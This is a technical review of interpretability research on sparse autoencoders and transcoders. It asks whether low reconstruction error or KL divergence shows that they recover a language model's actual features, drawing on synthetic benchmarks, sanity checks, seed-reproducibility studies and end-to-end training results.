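In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether artificial activations built from SAE features have plateaus around them, as real activations do. Artificial activations presumably would if features were all there is to an activation. The researchers replaced each active feature in a real activation with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original strengths. In a second version, they also preserved the angles between the strongest feature and the others. Both kinds of artificial activation had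 weaker plateaus than real ones, though the second kind came closer. They found that the SAE's reconstruction error contributed very little to this difference. The way features combine evidently matters, and a list of active features doesn't capture it.

They also moved real activations towards each kind of target in steps of length 0.5 and noted where the late activations changed fastest. The fastest change came after an average of 41 steps towards real activations, 43 towards the careful artificial ones, 50 towards the simple ones and 52 towards random vectors. All four directions subtract the original activation, which Lee and Heimersheim object to, but this is less of a problem for comparing the directions with one another because they share it.

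### Does the model treat feature directions differently?

A direct test of the reader's theory came two years later. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether an error concentrated on one feature leaves the plateau sooner than an error divided between two. They worked with six models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each of two directions they found how far they had to push an early activation before a late one changed by a set amount. They then pushed along mixtures of the two and fitted the rule

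aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

where a and b are the amounts of push in each direction when the change reaches the set level, each measured in units of what that direction needs alone. If p is 2, only the overall length of the push matters in these units, and an even mixture has to go exactly as far as a pure direction. This is what a quadratic response would give. If p is greater than 2, the mixture has to go further, so the model is more sensitive to the two directions than to blends of them.

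In Gemma-2-9B, the average p was 2.42 for directions obtained by contrasting matched prompts, such as sentences with "he" and with "she", and 2.28 for SAE features. It was between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control: uniformly random directions, the directions in which activations vary most, and averaged differences between unrelated activations. The last control resembles Lee and Heimersheim's mixture of real activations, so the result doesn't merely reflect where activations vary. For the contrasting-prompt directions, p was above 2 in all six models.

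The effect is real but small. When p is 2.28, an even mixture of two SAE features has to go only about 4% further than either feature alone. An error spread evenly over 100 features would have to go about a third further, if the same rule held. True features might show a larger effect. In a toy network whose features are known exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, much like the language models. When p is 3, an error spread over 100 features would have to go 2.2 times as far as an error in one. The reader's theory could therefore account for a little of Gurnee's gap or a lot of it, depending on how closely SAE features match the true ones.

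Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention other explanations. Real activations may lie on a curved surface within the space of possible activations, and later layers may push small departures back towards that surface, even if this doesn't depend on any particular feature directions. In preliminary work they also found directions with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features. A high p therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found something the model uses.

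### What the errors contain

Engels and colleagues found that SAE errors, unlike random errors, are closely related to the activations they disturb. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map to predict the error from the activation, with 150,000 activations for fitting and 97,000 others for testing. The map would have explained none of the variance in an error unrelated to the activation. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the SAE error vector, depending on the SAE, which they summarize as about half. A linear function of the activation predicted the error's size better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length, which they summarize as over 90%.

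So the SAEs repeatedly miss much of the same material. Engels and colleagues infer that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. Shrinkage can't fully explain the error, because an error due to shrinkage alone would lie along the activation itself, with an absolute cosine similarity of 1, and the predictable part of the error had a similarity of only about 0.5. Larger SAEs also had difficulty with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, which fits Gurnee's observation that the same tokens are difficult at several layers.

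The rest of the error is nonlinear, meaning that no linear map can predict it. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, larger dictionaries with the same L0 reduced only the linear part of the error and left the nonlinear part about the same size. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer ordinary features that the original SAE had not learned. If they are right, bigger SAEs of the same kind won't remove it.

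At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the lost cross-entropy the model recovered. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps a little more from the linear part.

This result is consistent with Gurnee's. Both parts come from the same SAEs' errors, each is probably spread over many directions, and the results are averaged over many tokens, so differences in sensitivity between individual directions could easily average out. The experiment also didn't include a random error of the same length, so the two parts could be equally harmful for their size and both be more harmful than a random error. For these SAEs, the experiment does rule out that the damage comes mainly from the part of the error that is hardest to predict.

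### Evidence from larger models

Gurnee's ratios and Lee and Heimersheim's reply are both based on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Later studies used different experiments to test the assumptions behind the dispute in larger models.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. Real activations generally get longer as they pass through a layer, but at many layers the artificial ones got shorter. A simple threshold on this growth separated the two well at the best layers, where a randomly chosen real activation grew more than a randomly chosen artificial one between 96.5% and 99.7% of the time. After several more layers the artificial vectors grew at nearly the normal rate, possibly because the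 model had moved them closer to typical activations.

This makes it harder to say what a realistic random error would be. The model's layers respond clearly differently to real activations and to vectors with the same mean and covariance. Lee and Heimersheim used such vectors only to choose directions, not as activations, so the finding doesn't directly undermine their result. But it means another improvement to the baseline could change the conclusion about SAE errors again, in either direction.

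Errors of equal length also have unequal effects in these larger models. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) concerns the directions that the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into logits, amplifies least. In Llama and Qwen models, the researchers replaced the part of an activation lying in those directions with the same part from another document, chosen because its most likely next token was the second most likely for the original. That token became the top prediction in 48 to 66% of cases, compared with 22 to 40% for a random replacement of equal length. A replacement from real text can thus have a much more specific effect than noise.

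FVU is also only weakly related to behaviour in SAEs for larger models. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests how well the effects of changing separate features predict the effect of changing several together. It compares six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks, including subject-verb agreement. FVU was almost unrelated to two measures of error in these predictions, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.03 over 1,800 cases per task, so it would have been almost no help in choosing an SAE on this test. A measure based on the features' combined effects did better, though its correlations were still modest, at 0.20 to 0.43. These prediction errors are not the same thing as KL.

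Reducing the right part of the error can still help. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error in the remaining directions by 33.9%, though overall explained variance would rise only from 99.96% to about 99.98%. Yet in the models where the dominant direction is strongest, SAEs trained this way raised cross-entropy by up to 44% less than standard SAEs with the same number of active features.

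When a test puts a reconstruction into a model, the later layers receive only the finished vector, so the KL can't depend on which features the SAE added up to make it. In the three-number example from earlier, features A and B, each with a strength of 5, produced the reconstruction (3, 7, 4). A single feature pointing along (3, 7, 4), with a strength of about 8.6, would produce the same vector. The squared error and all the model's later predictions would also be the same, even if the model treats A and B as separate.

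## Can a decomposition with low error be built from the wrong components?

Squared error and KL divergence can't show whether an SAE built its reconstruction from the features the model uses. Researchers can check this by testing SAEs on artificial data with features they chose, or by training several SAEs and comparing their dictionaries. In 2026, researchers did both and also proved that SAEs with almost unrelated features can all reach zero error.

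### Synthetic data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding up features from a list of 3,200 random directions. About 20 features were active at a time, with strengths of around 1. In one version, all features were active equally often. In a second, meant to be more like a language model, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

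They then trained SAEs of four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for every activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest feature strengths across a whole batch, so some activations get more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. Every SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, matching the data. To measure recovery, they matched each true feature to the most similar direction in the SAE's dictionary.

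With unequal feature frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none of them, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

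Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on each activation, which leaves less room for other ways of representing the data. They think the advantage is an artefact of the simple data, because on a real language model TopK SAEs scored little better than versions with random parts. That argument is weak, since they also hold that those scores can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features. TopK did best again when they tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

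### Is 71% a small error?

An SAE that explains 71% of the variance leaves 29% unexplained. This error is larger than the 15% that the same researchers' SAEs left on Gemma 2 2B and the 11.5% and 21.7% that Ameisen and colleagues reported for cross-layer transcoders. So the experiment shows that an SAE can miss most of the features when its error is moderate, which is less surprising than missing them when its error is small.

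Some of the error probably comes from the encoder rather than from wrong directions. An SAE's encoder has to decide in a single step which 20 of the 3,200 features are active. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1, so 20 active features produce a false reading of about ±0.45 on a typical inactive one. Roughly 40 inactive features would read above 1, the usual strength of an active feature. A trained encoder can do better than taking these readings directly, but even an SAE with the exact true directions might make a sizeable error.

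The figure of 7 to 9% also makes the failure look worse than it is, because it counts rare and common features equally. If an SAE recovers the most frequent 7 to 9% of features, it has found the directions behind 50 to 59% of all feature activity in this data. TopK's 43% would cover about 99%. Yet all four designs explained the same share of the variance, so someone who saw only that number could not have told that TopK had recovered far more than the other three.

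On SynthSAEBench, explained variance was a better guide. With 20 active features, the four designs came in the same order on explained variance as on their average similarity to the true features:

| Design | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

So reconstruction error gives some information about recovery when the designs have the same number of active features and different errors. But with 100 active features, JumpReLU explained 0.889 of the variance, nearly as much as TopK in the table, and its similarity was only 0.499.

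### Random parts in place of learned ones

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Instead, researchers usually support an SAE with indirect tests, such as whether people or other models can make sense of its features. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE does on these tests if it is prevented from learning some of its parts. They used three handicaps:

- A frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change during training.
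- A soft-frozen decoder has directions that can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder responds to a random pattern for each feature, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

Most of the SAEs had 73,728 features and read the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12. Three tests measured properties other than reconstruction error. In the interpretability test, one language model described a feature from texts that activated it strongly, and another used the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The probing test measured how well a single feature could identify a concept, such as a person's profession. The editing test swapped feature strengths between two prompts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

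The frozen SAEs came close to the trained ones. The scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures don't all come from the same frozen SAE, however. For BatchTopK with 160 active features, the full results were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
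| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No frozen version matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across two designs and three sites in two language models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of the comparisons and at editing in 20.

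The experiment is a null test. If an SAE with random directions scores high, a high score is not good evidence that a trained SAE has found the right directions. The trained SAE may still have found them, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

The results also depend on how random each frozen SAE was. Interpretability and probing depend on when a feature switches on, which the encoder determines, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder. Only freezing the encoder removes most of the learning that these two tests measure, and the SAE with a frozen encoder did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

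The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. The researchers calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any of the random starting points is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. But a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6 and still satisfy the 0.8 limit. Tighter limits are therefore more informative. With a limit of 0.95, such a direction can reach a similarity of only about 0.31, and the scores fell to 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for editing. Editing still worked quite well under this severe restriction, while probing lost more than a third of its margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing.

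In some settings the editing test seems to measure very little. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance, but its editing score was 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing can still score about 0.5. Without the frozen SAE for comparison, a researcher might have taken 0.527 for a modest success.

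### Zero error from unrelated features

Even a perfect reconstruction, let alone one with an error of 29% or 15%, can fail to settle which features are right. Delisle and Tan proved this in November 2026 for one simple kind of signal, in which every activation lies along a single direction v and only its size a varies. If there are at least three dimensions, four features in the dictionary and two allowed to be active at once, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct every activation with zero error. For any similarity threshold above zero, there are two of these SAEs whose active features all fall below it when compared with the other's.

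The proof builds such an SAE from pairs of features that lean away from v in opposite directions:

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v, and θ is the angle between each feature and v. If both features have strength a/(2 cos θ), their parts along u cancel and their parts along v add up to exactly a.

For example, let v be (1, 0, 0), let the activation be (7, 0, 0), and choose the angle so that cos θ is 0.28 and sin θ is 0.96. One SAE leans its features along the second axis, and each has a strength of 12.5:

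12.5 × (0.28, 0.96, 0) = (3.5, 12, 0)

12.5 × (0.28, −0.96, 0) = (3.5, −12, 0)

The sum is (7, 0, 0). Another SAE leans its features along the third axis instead, with directions (0.28, 0, 0.96) and (0.28, 0, −0.96), and the same strengths again give (7, 0, 0). Both SAEs have zero error and two active features, yet the cosine similarity between any feature of one and any feature of the other is only 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08. A larger angle between the features and the first axis would bring this closer to zero. Negative values of a need two more features pointing the opposite way, so the dictionary must have at least four.

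The two SAEs would also mislead a researcher who removed features one at a time to see which mattered. If one feature of its pair is removed, the first SAE outputs (3.5, 12, 0) or (3.5, −12, 0), a squared error of 156. If both are removed, it outputs zero, and the squared error is only 49. Each feature looks very important mostly because removing it leaves the other's sideways component uncancelled.

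Real activations vary in many directions, so the proof doesn't show that a whole dictionary is arbitrary. But many language models have one dominant direction, and the predicted pattern appears there. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of GPT-2 SAEs by how much removing each one raised the cross-entropy. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Most of the unmatched features pointed partly along the dominant direction. In four models, removing only the component perpendicular to that direction caused 88 to 100% of the rise in cross-entropy, as expected if the features were cancelling each other's perpendicular components.

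A penalty on the total strength of the active features removes the ambiguity in the one-dimensional case. In the example, the total strength is 25 for each pair but 7 for a single feature along v. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with a match in another SAE rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while error and sparsity changed by less than 1%. Features partly aligned with the dominant direction still made up 73% of the top 50, although the theory favours a single feature, but different SAEs now learned similar ones.

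The alternatives may also be less interchangeable in practice than in the proof. In eight models, Delisle and Tan retrained only the group of features most aligned with the dominant direction, starting from new random values. None of the 40 attempts came within 1% of the error that the original group reached with the same amount of training.

A penalty that leads SAEs to the same decomposition may lead them to the wrong one. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* points out that even exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary does not guarantee recovering the feature strengths that produced the data. Suppose the true features in a plane are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.6, 0.8) and D = (0.8, 0.6), and the network produces (1, 1) by adding A and B. Adding C and D, each with a strength of 0.71, also gives (1, 1). Both versions use two features and have no error,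 but A and B have a total strength of 2 and C and D only 1.43, so an SAE with a strength penalty would always use C and D.

### Do repeated training runs agree?

An SAE starts from random values, set by a number called the seed. If the data determined the features, SAEs with different seeds would learn the same dictionary, perhaps in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the dictionaries often differ. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them across seeds.

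Researchers may stop training when the error stops falling, which can be long before the dictionaries agree. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the data). Agreement between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, until the average similarity between a feature and its closest counterpart reached 0.73. Two random dictionaries would score about 0.30, since the closest of many random directions is always somewhat similar. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when training is short, the error can appear to have levelled off while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5% of the random level.

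In *Sanity Checks*, a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, against 86% at the end, even though most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. This suggests that an SAE with tens of thousands of directions can get a fairly good reconstruction by learning which ones to combine, before it has learned better directions.

More varied data helps too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference SAE's. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same reference feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the shared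 fraction was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

A looser criterion gives a much higher match rate. With 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same counterpart in the reference for 67% of features, regardless of how similar it was. But in one such pair, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature in the SAE trained on less data responded to medical words such as names of diseases, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

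Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as the data grows. The proof needs several conditions, including that training finds the best solution and that only one set of features is best. The second condition fails in the example with the leaning pairs, so two SAEs could learn different features there even with unlimited data and perfect training.

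Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give reasons to be less worried. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked whether each feature had a counterpart in the others, meaning a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs), and only 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Removing stable features also damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

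This seems to contradict the finding that GPT-2's most important features are the least reproducible. However, Delisle and Tan's problem features make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and across all features they too found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. Removing many features together can also do less harm than their individual effects suggest, as in the example where removing both features did less harm than removing one.

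Unstable features aren't just noise, because they lay in much the same region of activation space in different SAEs. This suggests that the SAEs found the same region but divided it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other SAEs. So a claim about what a region represents may hold across seeds even when a claim about one feature in it doesn't. The researchers don't say that every unstable feature arises this way.

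About 8% of features were still unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens. Letting TopK SAEs use 80 features at a time instead of 32 lowered the error, raising explained variance from 86% to 90%, but it also raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Classic SAEs with a strength penalty had almost no unstable features but explained only 83 to 86% of the variance. Anyone who chose among these SAEs by explained variance would have tended to choose the less reproducible ones, though the SAEs also differed in the number of active features.

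Checking whether features reappear across training runs can reveal some failures that interpretability scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The SAEs' features could still get high interpretability scores, but few reappeared across seeds. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction. High agreement may not last, however. Liu found that resetting inactive features during training raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of ordinary training. Even lasting agreement doesn't prove that the features are right, because every run may share the same bias.

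### A language model whose units are known

The synthetic data had known features but a large error, and errors were smaller on the real models, whose features are unknown. The *Sparse Transformer*, which Korznikov and colleagues introduced in October 2026, has known units and allows a small error. This five-layer model was trained on simple children's stories. At most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active for any token, so the MLP's output is exactly the sum of up to 8 vectors, one from each active neuron, each multiplied by a nonnegative strength.

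An SAE assumes that activations have this form. The researchers gave their SAE 8,192 features and allowed 8 to be active, so the true vectors were among the solutions it could have learned. They gave a transcoder the same dimensions. On the middle layer, the SAE's normalised error was 0.038 and the transcoder's was 0.01. Their average similarities to the true vectors, as given earlier, were 0.465 and 0.709. Random directions would score about 0.23, so both had learned something about the true vectors. But a direction with a similarity of 0.465 has only 22% of its squared length along the true vector, and one with a similarity of 0.709 has about half.

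This result is stronger evidence than the synthetic test that low error doesn't guarantee the right components. The SAE explained about 96% of the variance, but its directions were still far from the true ones, even though the correct dictionary was available to it and it had no excess features.

The transcoder did better although its task looks harder, since it sees only the MLP's input and must learn both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds. Korznikov and colleagues think that this extra demand rules out many convenient but wrong solutions. The transcoder might also have benefited from having the same form as the MLP, so they repeated the comparison with other numbers of active features and other designs, using three seeds each:

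| Setting | Transcoder error | Transcoder similarity | SAE error | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.661 | 0.068 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.709 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.720 | 0.025 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.701 | 0.045 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.559 | 0.053 | 0.365 |

The transcoder had better recovery and lower error in every row, but comparisons across rows suggest that the lower error doesn't fully explain the better recovery. The Matryoshka transcoder and the TopK SAE with 8 active features had the same error, 0.036, but similarities of 0.559 and 0.464. The transcoder with 4 active features had about the same error as the SAE with 16, but their similarities were 0.661 and 0.469. So the input each network received mattered, as well as how closely it reproduced the MLP's output.

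Within both methods, transcoders and SAEs, the TopK versions with lower error were still closer to the true vectors, though for the SAE the gain from 8 to 16 active features was tiny. A researcher choosing between two transcoders of the same design therefore has some reason to prefer the one with the smaller error. But the table gives no reason to expect that the better one has found the model's own units, since the best similarity was 0.720, at an error of 0.7%.

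Matching the neurons is a stricter standard for an SAE than for a transcoder. If two neurons nearly always fire together, their combined vector may be a fair description of what the output contains, but an SAE that learned it would score lower. The lower score would be fair if the SAE were used to claim which parts of the MLP did the computing. Ordinary MLPs, unlike the ones tested, don't limit how many neurons can be active, so it is uncertain whether transcoders would keep their advantage on them.

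## Does producing the same outputs mean taking the same route?

Researchers trained most of the SAEs and transcoders described so far to copy a layer's values, and checked the model's predictions only afterwards. They can also train an approximation to preserve the model's predictions directly. The approximation then doesn't have to reproduce anything that the predictions don't depend on, but the model may reach those predictions through different steps.

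### Training on predictions

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed this method for SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* and called it end-to-end training. They argue that the squared error used to train ordinary SAEs favours features that account for a lot of an activation, whether or not the model uses them much. An SAE with limited capacity may therefore fill its dictionary with patterns in the text that hardly affect the model's predictions.

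To train an end-to-end SAE, they put its output in place of the original activation, run the remaining layers, and compare the final predictions with the original ones. They then adjust the SAE to bring the two closer, without changing the model's own weights. They compared three losses:

local = squared error at the SAE's own layer + sparsity penalty

end-to-end = KL divergence of the final predictions + sparsity penalty

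end-to-end with downstream term = KL divergence + sparsity penalty + β · (squared error averaged over the later layers)

The local loss rewards an accurate copy of the activation, including the parts that later layers ignore, while the end-to-end loss rewards any reconstruction that leads to the right predictions. Braun and colleagues worried that the end-to-end loss was too permissive, because an SAE might learn a feature that exploits a later-layer transformation that the original model doesn't use, or uses for another purpose.

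The downstream term is meant to prevent this by penalising later activations that differ from the original ones, with β setting the strength of the penalty. An error at the SAE's layer stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so the term also indirectly penalises most errors at that layer. It does not penalise the SAE for omitting whatever later layers would have removed anyway.

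### Similar predictions from different activations

The main experiment used the residual stream halfway through GPT-2 Small, just before layer 6. Each SAE started with 46,080 features and trained on 400,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. Braun and colleagues then picked one SAE of each kind so that all three worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts. The original model's cross-entropy was 3.139.

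| Loss | Rise in cross-entropy | Active features per token | Features ever active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| End-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

The local SAE needed two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE for the same rise in cross-entropy. With equal numbers of active features, both kinds of end-to-end SAE raised cross-entropy less than 45% as much as the local kind did. A bigger dictionary or more training text hardly helped the local SAEs. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

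Comparing activations gave a different result from comparing predictions. The purely end-to-end SAE produced a much larger squared error than the local SAE at every later layer. With the downstream term added to the loss, the errors in later layers were almost the same as the local SAE's. SAEs at layers 2 and 10 showed the same pattern. So an SAE can match the predictions with few features and still keep the later activations close to the original ones. The purely end-to-end SAE's activations were further from the originals because its loss didn't penalize the difference.

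Braun and colleagues also trained each kind of SAE from two random seeds. The two local SAEs learned similar features, and so did the two with the downstream term. The two purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different features, although they did about equally well on cross-entropy and sparsity. The researchers infer that many different sets of features can produce the same predictions.

They are confident that the activations follow a different path, but say only that this could let the model reach its predictions by different computations. This caution is justified because they matched the SAEs on average cross-entropy, which can hide disagreements on individual tokens, and because a large difference in activations has more than one possible explanation.

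### Does a different activation mean a different computation?

Suppose an activation consists of three numbers. The first represents whether the text has mentioned whiskers, and the second whether it has mentioned purring. A different later neuron reads each of these two numbers and raises the logit of "cat" by the amount it reads. Nothing reads the third number. For a text that mentions only whiskers, the activation is (2, 0, 5).

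One SAE returns (2, 0, 0). Its squared error is 25, but the model still predicts "cat" because of the whiskers. Another returns (0, 2, 5). Its squared error is only 8, and the logit is again 2, but the model now predicts "cat" because of purring that the text never mentioned. The SAE with the smaller error has changed the computation. Weighting the errors by their effect on the output wouldn't reveal this, since neither error changes the output, so a researcher would have to look at the two neurons.

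Braun and colleagues found a real case that resembles the unread third number. Before layer 10, GPT-2 Small's activations vary most along a direction that has enormous values at the first token. The SAE with the downstream term reproduced this component well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996 with the original) but poorly at the others (0.262). When the researchers replaced the component at those other tokens with the one from a different text, the KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions with the most variance. The local SAE reproduced this component accurately, and 593 of its features lay in a cluster that pointed away from the direction, compared with two features for the SAE with the downstream term.

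This shows that an SAE can get a prominent part of an activation wrong with almost no effect on the model. But it concerns only one direction, in an SAE trained with the downstream term, so it doesn't show how much of the purely end-to-end SAE's error is similarly harmless.

Length is another possible explanation. At positions after the first token, the end-to-end SAE's outputs at layer 6 were on average 0.31 times as long as the original activations, compared with 0.56 for the SAE with the downstream term and 0.92 for the local SAE. An output 0.31 times as long as the original activation would have a squared error equal to 48% of the original's squared length, even if its direction were perfect. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so the shrinkage has little effect on the next layer. The sparsity penalty encourages shrinkage, as it does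 in ordinary SAEs.

Shrinkage can still change the direction of later activations. Suppose the residual stream is (4, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 1), which gives (4, 1). If the SAE shrinks the stream to (1, 0), the layer receives the same direction and again adds (0, 1), but the total is now (1, 1). The stream has turned by 45 degrees instead of 14, and rescaling can't undo that. When Braun and colleagues rescaled all activations to the same length before comparing them, both end-to-end kinds of SAE explained much more of the variance, but the overall pattern was the same. Differences in length therefore account for much, but not all, of the gap in activations.

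The disagreement between seeds is also ambiguous. Suppose two end-to-end SAEs learn features that do the same thing in the model, but each feature also has a component in a direction the model ignores. If the shared useful part has length 0.6, and the ignored parts each have length 0.8 and are perpendicular to each other, the cosine similarity between the features is only 0.36. The sparsity penalty should discourage this, because a feature with a useless component must activate more strongly to have the same effect. The version in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lacks this protection, because it replaces the penalty with TopK and uses KL divergence as the only term in the loss. Short training could also contribute to the disagreement, since dictionaries can keep converging long after the loss levels off.

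### Training on the measure of quality

Researchers judged SAEs by the rise in cross-entropy before anyone trained them to preserve the network's predictions. Braun and colleagues ask whether end-to-end training is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. They argue that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise measures of that directly.

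This is a good reason to want a low KL divergence, but it doesn't restore the measure's value as evidence. If an SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, a low KL is some sign that it has captured what the model uses. An SAE trained on KL would have a low KL whether or not it had done so. Likewise, once the downstream term is part of the loss, a small error in later layers is a weaker sign that the SAE has preserved the model's computation.

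Later experiments support the worry. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) briefly fine-tuned an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that had already been trained on squared error, using either KL divergence alone or KL divergence and squared error together. The two versions had nearly the same validation loss, but the one fine-tuned on KL divergence alone had a much larger squared error. Karvonen attributes this to several paths through the model leading to similar predictions.

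Improving the predictions may not require better features either. In Karvonen's experiments, a short final stage of training on both measures closed 20 to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the original model and the model with the SAE. Adjusting the SAE's weights by only a rank-2 matrix gave more than half of that benefit. Other small corrections to the SAE's output or to the model also helped, but combining them added little. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share some simple, easily corrected fault.

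SAEs that Karvonen trained on both measures from the start had about the same cross-entropy as the others but scored notably worse on several other tests. One was the editing test described earlier, in which a researcher tries to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city. Karvonen suggests that these SAEs may have found fundamentally different features. The low scores might also come from training on consecutive tokens, which end-to-end training requires, instead of tokens shuffled from many texts. The tests may also favour tidy features over the ones the model uses, in which case the low scores wouldn't mean that these SAEs are worse.

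The most direct evidence of overfitting comes from transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions of a four-layer language model, then ran them in arrangements that differed from training, using the clean-input, error-propagating and single-layer tests described earlier. The transcoders overfitted to their training objective, while the researchers' own parameter-decomposition method did not. How well the transcoders matched the model's predictions therefore depended partly on the training conditions, perhaps because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors.

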